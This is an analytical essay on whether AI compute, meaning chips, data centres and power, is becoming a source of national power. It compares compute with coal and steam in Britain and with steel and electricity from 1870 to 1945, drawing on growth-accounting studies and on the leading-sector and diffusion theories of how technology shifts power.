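# Compute and national power: a comparison with earlier technological revolutions, and the shift from algorithms to infrastructure

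## The claim about compute and national power, and how power is measured

Compute is the capacity to carry out the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that both use. People who followed AI used to see it mainly as a contest between researchers over methods. Many analysts now see it as a contest over equipment, and some of them count compute, like coal, steel and oil, as a source of national power. The first claim is about what decides who leads in AI and the second is about what makes a country powerful, so one can accept either without the other.

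In *The AI race isn’t about models, it’s about infrastructure*, Alex Capri (2026) says flatly that the United States will "stay dominant" in AI so long as it controls the infrastructure beneath the models: data centres, cloud services, servers, undersea cables and the business that has grown up around Nvidia, the American company that by his figure holds roughly 85 percent of the market for the chips that train the leading models. Capri, a former executive who teaches at the National University of Singapore, was writing in Fortune in August, when cheap and capable models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had made the American lead look thin. He thinks the models are a distraction. His argument rests mostly on the leverage that controlling infrastructure gives the United States. In 2020 American regulators blocked the Hong Kong leg of a Pacific cable that Google and Meta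 were backing, and some 13,000 kilometres of cable that the companies had already laid stayed unused on the ocean floor. American law can also oblige American cloud companies to hand over data that they store abroad.

*The Compute Coalition* (2026), a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, states the claim about national power well. "Technological revolutions have always elevated new resources to strategic importance," they write. The internal combustion engine did this for oil, and railways did it for steel and coal a generation earlier. They expect AI to do it for compute, because they think countries that run AI at scale will grow faster, do science faster and fight better than countries that do not. They also draw a comparison with OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, arguing that a country or bloc with a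 single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure could do real harm if it could credibly switch that share off.

Their reasoning is more careful than the comparison with oil suggests. AI needs talent, data and compute, and they call compute the input most open to deliberate policy because a data centre creates value from the day it opens, officials can track where chips are, and very few companies supply them. These are good reasons for governments to pay attention to compute, but they don't establish that it matters more than talent. The paper also takes the parallel with coal and steel as a premise.

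### What compute consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's output fits a body of data. Inference is running the finished model for its users, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Both consist mostly of simple multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time, so both run on AI chips, which are processors built for such parallel work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google also makes AI chips, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei makes Ascend chips. Since chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

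Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025 and had a capacity of more than 200 megawatts. The largest planned sites will draw several gigawatts, and a typical nuclear power plant produces one gigawatt.

Better methods can stand in for some of this hardware. Researchers call the amount a model achieves per unit of compute its algorithmic efficiency, and they define effective compute as a product:

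effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents and methods three times as efficient as a rival's is level with that rival's 150,000. The two factors count equally in this calculation, but people disagree about how long an advantage in either lasts. Competitors can all learn a method from a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, whereas each must buy or build its own chips. Some developers also publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips for inference can run these open-weight models without paying to train them. To the extent that methods spread more easily than chips, infrastructure leadership (an advantage from owning or hosting the equipment) looks more durable than algorithm leadership (an advantage in methods and the people who devise them).

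The word "infrastructure" also covers at least five things that need not be in the same country. Chip design is largely American, and Nvidia reinforces its position with CUDA, the software most AI developers use, which makes changing suppliers expensive. Manufacturing happens mainly in Asia. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the memory, and companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the servers. The most advanced chip factories need machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Capri concedes that this limits American dominance, but argues that Taiwan and South Korea earn too much from the arrangement to use their position as a weapon. That is a judgement about their motives, which could change.

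A country can also host a data centre without owning it. If Microsoft builds one in Kenya, Kenya can tax it, inspect it and insist on local partners, but it does not control the models that run there, and those models will fall behind unless the foreign provider keeps updating them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who give this example, still think hosting is valuable, because a company that has sunk capital in a country is easier to bargain with than one that serves it from another continent. They also worry about states that host no data centres, because a foreign provider might throttle access in a crisis and AI capability cannot be stockpiled like fuel.

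Electricity, the fifth element, matters to developers more for how soon they can get it than for its price, which an analogy with coal can obscure. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of building a data centre, while power generally costs less than 10 percent of its yearly revenue in the United States. In the Carnegie model of a 100-megawatt American site, doubling the price of electricity lowers the project's lifetime value by $441 million, and opening a year late lowers it by about $550 million. Developers will therefore pay a great deal for power they can have soon. The constraint is time to power, the time from a project's approval to the day its chips run. Carnegie estimates this at about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, but stresses that such estimates are rough.

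### Counting national power

Whether compute adds to national power depends on what national power is, and political scientists have never agreed on that. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) call attempts to quantify it "fraught with methodological difficulty". Much of the difficulty is that power can mean either the resources a country holds or its success in getting its way, a distinction that RAND, an American research institute, drew out in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (2000). Resources are easier to count, but governments want them in order to get their way.

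The usual count of resources is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It belongs to the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on states and their conflicts. The current release, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components:

- total population and urban population
- iron and steel production and energy consumption
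- military personnel and military expenditure

Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) defines power as the ability of a nation "to exercise and resist influence" and explains the calculation. For each component in each year, the researchers add up the figures of all states and work out what share of the total each state has. A state's score is the plain average of its six shares:

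CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A state with shares of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7.6 percent scores 0.031. All components have equal weight, and the score always lies between 0 and 1.

A third of the score thus rests on the physical inputs of the industrial age. The researchers use pig iron for the years to 1899 and steel from 1900, because by about then steel had become the main product and nearly every producer ranked the same in both metals. Steel output has been falling in some of the richest countries, but the researchers keep the measure because, they say, the fall reflects a general shift from heavy industry to computers and information processing. This is an odd defence, since an index of strength should not lower a country's score for making that shift. It can also overrate a country for its heavy industry, as in the well-known case of Soviet steel. The project has considered adding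 semiconductors or personal computers but did not reach a decision. For now, an AI data centre affects the index mainly through the energy it uses, which counts towards the score of the country that hosts it, whoever owns the chips.

RAND recounts that the political scientist Bruce Russett went further, surveying the candidates for a single measure of power and settling on total consumption of fuel and electricity. All such totals can be poor guides to who wins. In one study RAND cites, of wars and disputes between 1816 and 1976, the side with the greater military capability on the eve of war won less than half the time, and the weaker side won almost two-thirds of its wars. CINC's creators never offered it as the best predictor of victory. They meant it to record what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, and they left the link to success as a question for research.

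Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks the link fails partly because the totals are gross. In *The Power of Nations* (2018) he argues that indicators such as GDP, military spending and CINC add up a country's assets without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A poor country with a huge population has a large economy and a large army, but uses most of both to keep itself running. Beckley wants a net figure that measures what is left over for use against others. Since nobody has direct data on these costs for two centuries, he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a proxy, with GDP representing size and GDP per head representing efficiency. This measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than the gross indicators did. It also improved the statistical fit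 of most of the recent studies in leading journals in which he substituted it for the original indicator.

An exchange in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply, shows how much the choice of measure matters. David Kang, a reviewer, points out that China has four times the population of the United States and so can catch up with a GDP per head only a quarter as high. Ding answers with Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head. At that point the two economies would be the same size, but China's score would be a quarter of the American one. Ding puts China's present GDP at around 65 percent of the American figure, which with Kang's population ratio gives a score of about a tenth. The measure is crude. It gives size and efficiency equal weight for simplicity, and other scholars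 prefer to subtract an estimate of subsistence costs from GDP. Still, it fits the historical record better than the alternatives that ignore costs.

Some analysts have begun to count compute itself. Digital Today reports that Morgan Stanley analysts have proposed a "GDI", or gross domestic intelligence, which compares countries by their access to GPUs, network equipment and data centres. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest measuring a nation's power in AI by its total computing capacity in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ calculations a second) and the number of frontier models, the most capable of their time, that it can deploy from the current and earlier generations. They borrow the idea from air forces, where a few of the newest aircraft can beat many old ones. They call the measure notional, and it assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power. Their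 model also leaves out improvements in training methods, so it cannot show how much algorithms matter compared with hardware. Both proposals are open to Beckley's objection to gross totals, because they do not subtract the costs of electricity, capital and replacing chips every few years.

### Two theories of technology and power

Measures of national power describe the balance at one moment. A claim that compute will shift that balance also requires a theory of how technology changes power, and there are two main ones.

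The older one is the leading-sector theory, whose best-known statement is George Modelski and William Thompson's *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). RAND adopts its core claim that a great power first dominates a cycle of economic innovation and then uses the proceeds to build military strength, which in turn protects the economic advantage. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, as cotton textiles and chemicals once were. The country that makes the breakthroughs has a near-monopoly and earns exceptional profits until others catch up.

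Ding's diffusion theory, from his 2024 book, starts from general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity, which keep improving, come to be used in most sectors and lead to further inventions. Ding argues that it matters little who invents such a technology. In his account, the country that rises is the one that spreads it fastest through its whole economy, which it can do because it has trained a wide base of ordinary engineers to apply it. He calls this base skill infrastructure, and he tests the theory on Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan across three industrial revolutions.

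The theories differ most clearly on timing. Under the leading-sector theory, a country benefits early, while the new industry is growing fast and rivals are still behind. Ding expects a long delay, often of decades, before a general-purpose technology raises productivity. In the leading-sector theory, a country pulls ahead through invention and the monopoly that follows, whereas Ding thinks it does so later, during adoption, when the technique may be common knowledge. The leading-sector theory also predicts that most growth will come from a few spectacular industries. If Ding is right, growth is spread thinly over many industries, including dull ones.

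The reviewers in Drezner and colleagues find Ding's case against the leading-sector theory persuasive but raise objections to his own theory. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, so the theory can explain the past but can't guide decisions. Ding replies that scholars have begun to identify these technologies early, for instance by counting how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how to recognize good skill infrastructure before the outcome is known. Ding admits that he does not specify its exact form, which changed from evening lectures for mechanics to degrees in computer science. That leaves some risk of circular reasoning, of calling a country's institutions good because its technology spread. Wei and Solingen also ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could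 hinder diffusion at home.

According to the leading-sector theory, chips and data centres are the new industry, and the countries that dominate it will earn the profits and then gain the power. Ding draws nearly the opposite lesson for AI. He thinks the United States is well placed to win the race to adopt it, and that American policymakers worry too much about keeping the newest inventions from China. If he is right, a country with many capable engineers might rent its compute, much as a country without coal could import it. But if the owners of compute can refuse to rent it out, the spread of AI depends on who holds the machines, and leadership in infrastructure matters under either theory.

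Comparing earlier technologies on four questions can help to decide this. The first is who held the physical input. For coal that was largely a matter of geology, while the designer, maker, host and owner of compute may belong to four different countries. The second is whether the country that held the input gained from it, or the countries that used it. The third is how long the gain took, since a gain within a few years supports the leading-sector theory and a lag of decades supports Ding's. The fourth is whether rivals could buy the input or copy the technique that made it valuable. Where they could, holding the input brought a country revenue and perhaps a head start, but little of the power to shut others out that Capri's argument depends on.

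## Coal and steam in Britain, 1760–1870

Britain is the usual example when people call a fuel or a machine a source of national power. As early as 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons linked "the Progress of the Nation" with "the Probable Exhaustion of Our Coal-Mines" in the subtitle of *The Coal Question*. The best-known modern case for coal is the historian E. A. Wrigley's, which *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) summarizes before testing. In an economy without coal, nearly all energy came from the land, as food for people and animals or as wood to burn, so a country that wanted more energy soon ran short of fields and forest. Smelting 10,000 tons of iron meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. Coal removed that limit. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal England mined in 1800 would have required 11 million acres of woodland, a third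 of the country's area.

The change is clearest in iron. In 1709 Abraham Darby worked out how to smelt ore with coke, a purified form of coal, and British iron output rose from about 28,000 tonnes a year in the 1750s to 2.5 million by 1850. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research to the public, cites an estimate that charcoal from half the land in Britain would have been enough to make at most 1.25 million tonnes. Because the CINC index counts iron and energy, nineteenth-century Britain scores high on it almost by definition. Its high score therefore doesn't show whether coal made the country richer, or how soon, and economic historians have had to find out in other ways.

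### The engine and its coal

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines, which flooded below about 50 metres. The engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled the cylinder with water, so that the steam condensed and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down. Cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the fuel. In 1769 James Watt patented a design that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, and his engines were in commercial use by 1776.

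Watt's engines still worked at low pressure. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive enough to be worth saving. High-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until the early 1840s, when the Lancashire boiler was introduced. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, once physicists had explained why it saved fuel.

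Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower, Watt's 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2. He prints these figures as pounds per year, which must be a slip for pounds per hour. One horsepower-hour is about 2.7 megajoules of work, and a pound of good coal releases about 14 megajoules of heat. At 2 pounds an hour, the best engines turned about a tenth of their heat into work, which is believable, and at 30 pounds Newcomen's turned less than 1 percent. If the figures were annual, a Newcomen engine running 3,000 hours a year would have delivered about 20 times as much energy as its coal contained.

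Mill owners were slow to buy steam engines. The table gives Crafts's figures for the power installed in Britain and for the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, including coal, labour and the engine. The costs are not adjusted for inflation. They are for a textile mill near cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
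|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam did not catch up with water power until 1830, six decades after Watt's patent. At that point engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. The cost of steam had not fallen in the previous 30 years, and water wheels were still cheaper for many users. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton, while farming and most services had hardly any.

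### What steam added to growth

Growth accounting, the method Crafts used, divides the growth of an economy among its causes. In the basic version, each input contributes its growth rate multiplied by the share of national income that goes to its owners, and whatever growth remains counts as higher productivity:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + productivity growth

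Crafts treated steam as a separate kind of capital and asked how much it added to the growth of output per worker. His answer has two parts. Workers had more steam power to use, and each unit of that power became cheaper to supply:

steam's contribution = (steam's share of income × growth of steam horsepower per worker) + saving from cheaper steam power

In his figures for 1870 to 1910, income from engines was 2.2 percent of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, so the first part is 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. For the second part, he converted the yearly cost of a horsepower into 1900 prices, which gives £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. The saving of £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to £37.67 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 points a year. The two parts add up to 0.14 points a year.

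Crafts did similar sums for earlier periods and for railways, which ran entirely on steam. The results are in percentage points of growth in output per worker each year:

| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

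Steam added almost nothing to growth in the best-known decades of the industrial revolution. Its contribution peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about 80 years after Watt's engine. Crafts concludes that an account of nineteenth-century growth resting mainly on steam is "surely misconceived", which may be a little harsh. His figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and by about 1.15 percent a year from 1831 to 1873. Steam would then account for about a twentieth of growth before 1830 and roughly a third at its peak, which is a large share for one technology.

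The delay arose mainly because engineers needed decades to learn how to burn coal well. Britain had plenty of coal throughout. The fall from 30 pounds of coal to 2 is steam's closest parallel to a gain in algorithmic efficiency. This suggests that Britain needed better methods before it could gain much from its coal.

The calculation has gaps. Records are poor between 1800, when Watt's patent expired, and 1838, when factory returns began. Crafts assumed that steam power did not get cheaper to supply between 1800 and 1830. He tried other plausible values and says they would not change his main conclusions. More seriously, he left out spillovers, the gains an engine makes possible elsewhere that bring its owner no income. Before 1850 these were probably small, because inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power. Later they may have been much larger. The Corliss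 engine, which reached Britain in 1861, gave a smoother flow of power that suited big factories, and steamships cut the cost of trade. Counting such effects would raise the later figures most, so the long delay would remain.

Crafts also compared steam with information and communications technology. Computers, software and telecoms equipment added 0.68 points a year to the growth of American labour productivity from 1974 to 1990 and about 1.8 points from 1996 to 2001. Steam's largest contribution was 0.38 points. Part of the gap comes from the American practice of adjusting computer prices for quality, which Crafts reckons inflates the figure by a little under 0.2 points, but that still leaves about half a point for 1974–90. The underlying difference is in how fast prices fell. "There was no equivalent to Moore's Law in the age of steam," Crafts writes, meaning the regular doubling of the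 number of transistors on a chip. The cost of a steam horsepower took 150 years to fall by seven-eighths. Crafts suggests that when people in the 1980s wondered why computers were doing so little for productivity, the real puzzle was why they had expected so much so soon.

### The railway boom

Most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870 came from railways, and Britain built them quickly. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s about 7,000 miles were open, including the main trunk routes, and by 1855 the railways' capital stock equaled 30 percent of annual GDP. The network eventually reached about 20,000 miles. Traffic grew faster than track, from about 60 million train miles a year in the early 1850s to 200 million by the mid-1870s and just over 400 million in 1910.

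At first the economy gained mainly from having more capital. Of the 0.16 points that railways added each year between 1830 and 1850, Crafts attributes 0.14 to building the network and only 0.02 to greater efficiency. Between 1850 and 1870, when companies had better engines, track and signals and used their lines more intensively, efficiency contributed 0.14 of the 0.26 points. The largest gain came 20 to 40 years after the first line, much sooner than with the stationary engine but well after investment began.

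One can also ask how much worse off the country would have been without railways, given that it already had canals. Economic historians call the answer the social saving:

social saving = (price of water transport − price of rail transport) × quantity carried by rail

Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, quotes Gary Hawke's estimate that railways saved England and Wales £9.7 million in transport costs in 1850, or just under 2 percent of Britain's GDP of £523 million. This is an upper limit, because some of the traffic would never have moved at the higher price of other transport. Hawke also found that railways had little influence on where industry settled, since Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals.

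Crafts describes investors' profits as "quite modest", and his figures put average railway profits at about 2 percent of GDP between 1850 and 1870. Much of the benefit of cheaper transport went to passengers and to firms that sent goods by rail. Modest profits are hard to reconcile with the leading-sector theory, which predicts exceptional ones.

### Cities near coal

Steam engines were only one use of coal. It also smelted iron and heated homes, and an account of engines misses most of that. Fernihough and O'Rourke looked instead for the effect of coal on the growth of cities. They gathered the populations of 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900 and measured the distance from each to the nearest of 124 major coalfields. Their reasoning was that closeness to coal should have mattered much more once the new coal-using technologies had arrived. In simplified form, the equation they estimated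 is:

ln(population) = city effect + year effect + β × ln(closeness to coal) × (1 after 1750, 0 before)

The city effect accounts for whatever always made London larger than other places, and the year effect accounts for the general growth of European cities. β then measures the extra growth of cities near coal after 1750. Fernihough and O'Rourke also let each country follow its own path over time and controlled for factors such as soil, rivers and distance from the Atlantic.

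One difficulty is that people may have opened coalfields because there was a city nearby to supply. To address this, the study used closeness to rock from the Carboniferous period, some 300 million years ago, as an instrument. Such rock often contains coal, and no city could have influenced where it lies. The instrument also reduces the errors that come from mapping small, poor coalfields in the same way as large, rich ones.

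Before 1750, closeness to coal made no detectable difference to city size. After 1750, halving a city's distance from coal went with a population about 15 percent larger (β = 0.196). Fernihough and O'Rourke estimated how large cities would have been in 1900 without this effect, and concluded that the new uses of coal explain around 60 percent of the growth of Europe's urban population from 1750 to 1900. Their estimate is 65 percent, or 52 percent excluding the United Kingdom.

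I would treat the direction of this result as solid, but the 60 percent as sensitive to how it is estimated. Without the instrument, the shares are 31 and 11 percent. With the instrument and a period starting in 1850, the share is 106 percent, which implies that Europe's cities would have shrunk over the next half-century without coal. The 60 percent also depends on the definition of closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres. The logarithm of closeness is therefore zero at 10,000 kilometres, so the world "without coal" is in effect one in which every city is that far from a coalfield. Using 1,000 instead of 10,000 would leave β the same, but the cities of 1900 in that imagined world would be 57 percent larger and coal's share of the growth a good deal smaller. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) published the study in *The Economic Journal* under the same title, with an abstract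 that gives no percentage but says that after 1750 cities closer to coalfields grew "substantially faster" than those further away.

Hanlon (2020), in *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, found that heavy industrial coal use substantially reduced the long-run growth of British cities between 1851 and 1911.

### Did Britain need its own coal?

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, took almost the opposite view from Wrigley. They built new series for coal prices at the mine and in the market, firewood prices, and coal rents, the payments mine operators made to landowners for the right to dig. Rents were small, whereas they should have been large if coal in the ground had been a scarce source of wealth. In the 2006 working paper, Clark and Jacks conclude that owning coal reserves made "a negligible contribution" to English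 incomes. They think output grew mainly because demand did, and that it could have expanded at any time before 1760.

Clark and Jacks also imagined a Europe without coal, in which Britain had to import the same energy as timber from the Baltic. They estimated that this would have cost no more than 4 percent of GDP even in the 1860s. Fernihough and O'Rourke call the calculation "heroic", and it does seem optimistic. By the 1820s Britain's coal provided as much energy as a forest covering the island could supply, and timber merchants could hardly have met that demand at a price near the old one. Clark and Jacks answer that the revolution in textiles would have been well under way before fuel ran short.

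*England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, makes a different objection. It argues that Clark and Jacks's finding that mining did not become more productive has no bearing on how much coal mattered to the people who burned it. This is a good point about mining, but it does not refute the timber calculation.

The three results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Crafts estimated how much steam engines and railways added to output per worker each year. Clark and Jacks estimated how much poorer Britain would have been if it had had to buy its energy elsewhere. Fernihough and O'Rourke found where cities grew, but a city near coal can grow by attracting people and factories that would otherwise have gone to other places. Comparing cities can't easily separate such moves from growth in Europe as a whole, and a larger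 population is not always a richer one. Coal could therefore have determined where industry settled while adding only modestly to income per head.

Coal's importance to national power depends largely on whether countries without it could buy it, and they often could. The historian Joel Mokyr notes that the Dutch could import coal by sea, and argues that a lack of coal cannot explain why Ireland failed to industrialise. Irish buyers paid 100 to 150 percent more for British coal than the British did, but fuel was at most 4 percent of costs outside the metal industries. He puts the total handicap at no more than 10 percent, which lower Irish wages should have more than offset. Outside the metal industries, coal was more like a data centre's electricity than its chips. Ironmaking, however, needed so much fuel that distance from coal mattered, and even sceptics of coal's importance accept that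 it influenced where ironworks were built.

### Machines and mechanics

In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview about the research behind his book, Jeffrey Ding says that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because it spread iron machinery through its whole economy more effectively. He attributes this to a higher average level of technical literacy, with many mechanics and machinists who could put the new machines to work in different trades. His explanation does not depend on coalfields, and he thinks people pay too much attention to cotton, the spectacular new industry of the time, and to heroes such as Watt.

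Ding's theory predicts the delay that Crafts found, but it fits less well with how narrowly growth was spread. In his 2002 paper, Crafts attributes 0.46 of the 0.78 percentage points of annual growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860 to six modernised sectors (cotton, woollens, iron, canals, ships and railways). He concludes that productivity did not rise evenly across the economy. Ding could reply that iron supports his theory and that two-fifths of the growth came from other sectors, but a few industries still contributed more than he suggests.

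Timing is a worse problem for the leading-sector theory, which expects the gain to come before rivals catch up. By the middle of the nineteenth century, ironmasters and mill owners were using coke furnaces and steam engines on all the coalfields of northern France, Belgium and western Germany, but steam made its largest contribution to British growth in the two decades after that.

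## Steel, electricity and oil, 1870–1945

In 1880 Britain still made more of the world's manufactured goods than any other country, about 23 percent by the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimate, compared with 15 percent for the United States and 8.5 percent for Germany. By 1913 the American share was 32 percent, the German 15 and the British 14. Britain fell even further behind in steel, making less than 8 million tonnes in 1913, while Germany made more than 17 million and the United States about 32 million. Rails, warships and heavy guns all required large amounts of steel, so steel tonnage was an obvious measure of power before 1914, and it is still one of the six components of the CINC index.

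Whether Germany had overtaken Britain depends on the measure used. The table compares both challengers with Britain, which is set at 1. The manufacturing totals come from Bairoch, the GDP figures from the economist Angus Maddison and the figures for output per worker from the economic historian Stephen Broadberry. The last row applies Beckley's measure to Maddison's figures.

| Measure, about 1913 (Britain = 1) | United States | Germany |
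|---|---|---|
| Steel output | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Manufacturing output | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Output per worker in manufacturing | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GDP per head | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The United States was ahead on every measure, though only narrowly in income per head. Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, but its people were on average about a quarter poorer, largely because so many of them still worked on small farms. Britain remained stronger than Germany on Beckley's measure. The claim that Germany had passed Britain by 1913 is based on totals, mostly those for heavy industry.

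Broadberry also found that American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, so the gap in manufacturing can't explain why the American economy as a whole moved ahead afterwards. He argues that both the United States and Germany gained on Britain mainly by moving workers out of farming and becoming more productive in services. This counts against theories that attribute the change to one industry or one machine. Britain was also slowing down. *The False Start* (2025), a study of British electrification in the 1880s, notes that revisions to the national accounts have strengthened the impression of a late-Victorian "malaise".

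### Dyes and machine tools

Germany led the most scientific of the new industries, and in 1913 its companies made at least 85 percent of the world's dyestuffs. Ding, who treats this period as the second test of his diffusion theory, thinks this is a problem for the rival view that dominance of a new industry lifts a country to the top. On that view Germany should have taken Britain's place, but the United States pulled ahead while importing most of its dyes. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding said that the United States was "very far from the scientific research frontier" at the time, and that Britain and Germany had the advantage in chemical inventions.

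Ding argues that the Americans were better at adopting interchangeable-parts manufacturing. Improved machine tools, which cut and shape wood and metal, could make each part so precisely that any copy would fit. Workers could then assemble a product without filing every piece by hand, and a mechanic could repair it with a spare part. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars could all use the same lathes and milling machines, so Ding counts machine tools as a general-purpose technology even though the industry that built them was small.

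Ding's evidence for the spread of machine tools is the number of potential users in the United States, which rose from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. The American population quadrupled in that time, so their share of the population rose about fourfold. Ding credits the engineers and machinists who could put the tools to work in one trade after another. His account of chemistry is similar. As Wei and Solingen summarize it in Drezner and colleagues, German scientists made the discoveries, but American companies scaled up basic chemical processes across many industries. Electricity also fits the pattern. Both countries had strong electrical manufacturers, but the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per person as Germany in 1912.

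A leading-sector theorist could reply that dyes were a small business, whereas steel was a huge one that the United States dominated. The electricity figure can support either theory, because electric power was itself a new, fast-growing industry in which the Americans were ahead. Ding's count of potential users only measures how many people might have used machine tools, not how much the tools raised output. Wei and Solingen suggest that a country with an early monopoly on a technology may also be more likely to spread it widely, which would make the two theories hard to separate.

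Germany's dyes weaken the strict version of the leading-sector theory, in which success depends on inventing first and shutting others out. The American case easily fits a looser version, in which a country rises by producing more than anyone else in several growing industries. But that version is close to Ding's argument, since the Americans had copied or bought many of the techniques they used on such a scale.

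### From the steam shaft to the electric motor

Electricity arrived too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates its first use in driving factory machinery to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving American factory machinery, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light, according to the economist Paul David's figures, cited in Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

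David (1990) made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He reminded economists who were puzzled by the computer's small effect on productivity that the same had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. In a longer version of the essay, David (1989) grouped the two machines as "general purpose engines" but warned against taking the analogy literally. Devine had already used engineers' papers and trade journals to work out what was happening inside the factories.

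A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Belts and pulleys connected these line shafts to the machines below, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The entire system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

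The first factories to use electricity changed very little. Their owners replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. In a textile mill, a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. The switch helped small workshops, because small steam engines wasted a great deal of fuel, and it let a mill use power from a waterfall some miles away, but it did not change how people worked inside the building.

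Engineers next adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in the early 1890s. A manager could switch off one department while the others ran, and could place departments in separate wings. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making most goods. The saving was therefore less than 1 percent of total cost, too little to persuade many owners to scrap a working steam plant.

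The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It cost more to install because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's hardest task, and together the motors might need five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same machines. But the machines no longer depended on shafts, so engineers could arrange them in the order the work passed through them, leave the ceiling clear for travelling cranes, and add a new department without rebuilding the old ones. Because the walls did not have to carry heavy shafting, companies could build light, single-storey factories.

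In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same space, machinery and workers. Such reports came mostly from enthusiasts and satisfied customers. The industry-wide figures Devine collected show little sign of these gains for almost 20 years. Both productivity indexes in the table start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
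|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electric motors took over half of the work, but output per hour grew by only about 1.2 percent a year and output per unit of capital fell. In the next ten years, about 40 years after Edison's first sales, output per hour grew by more than 5 percent a year and output per unit of capital rose.

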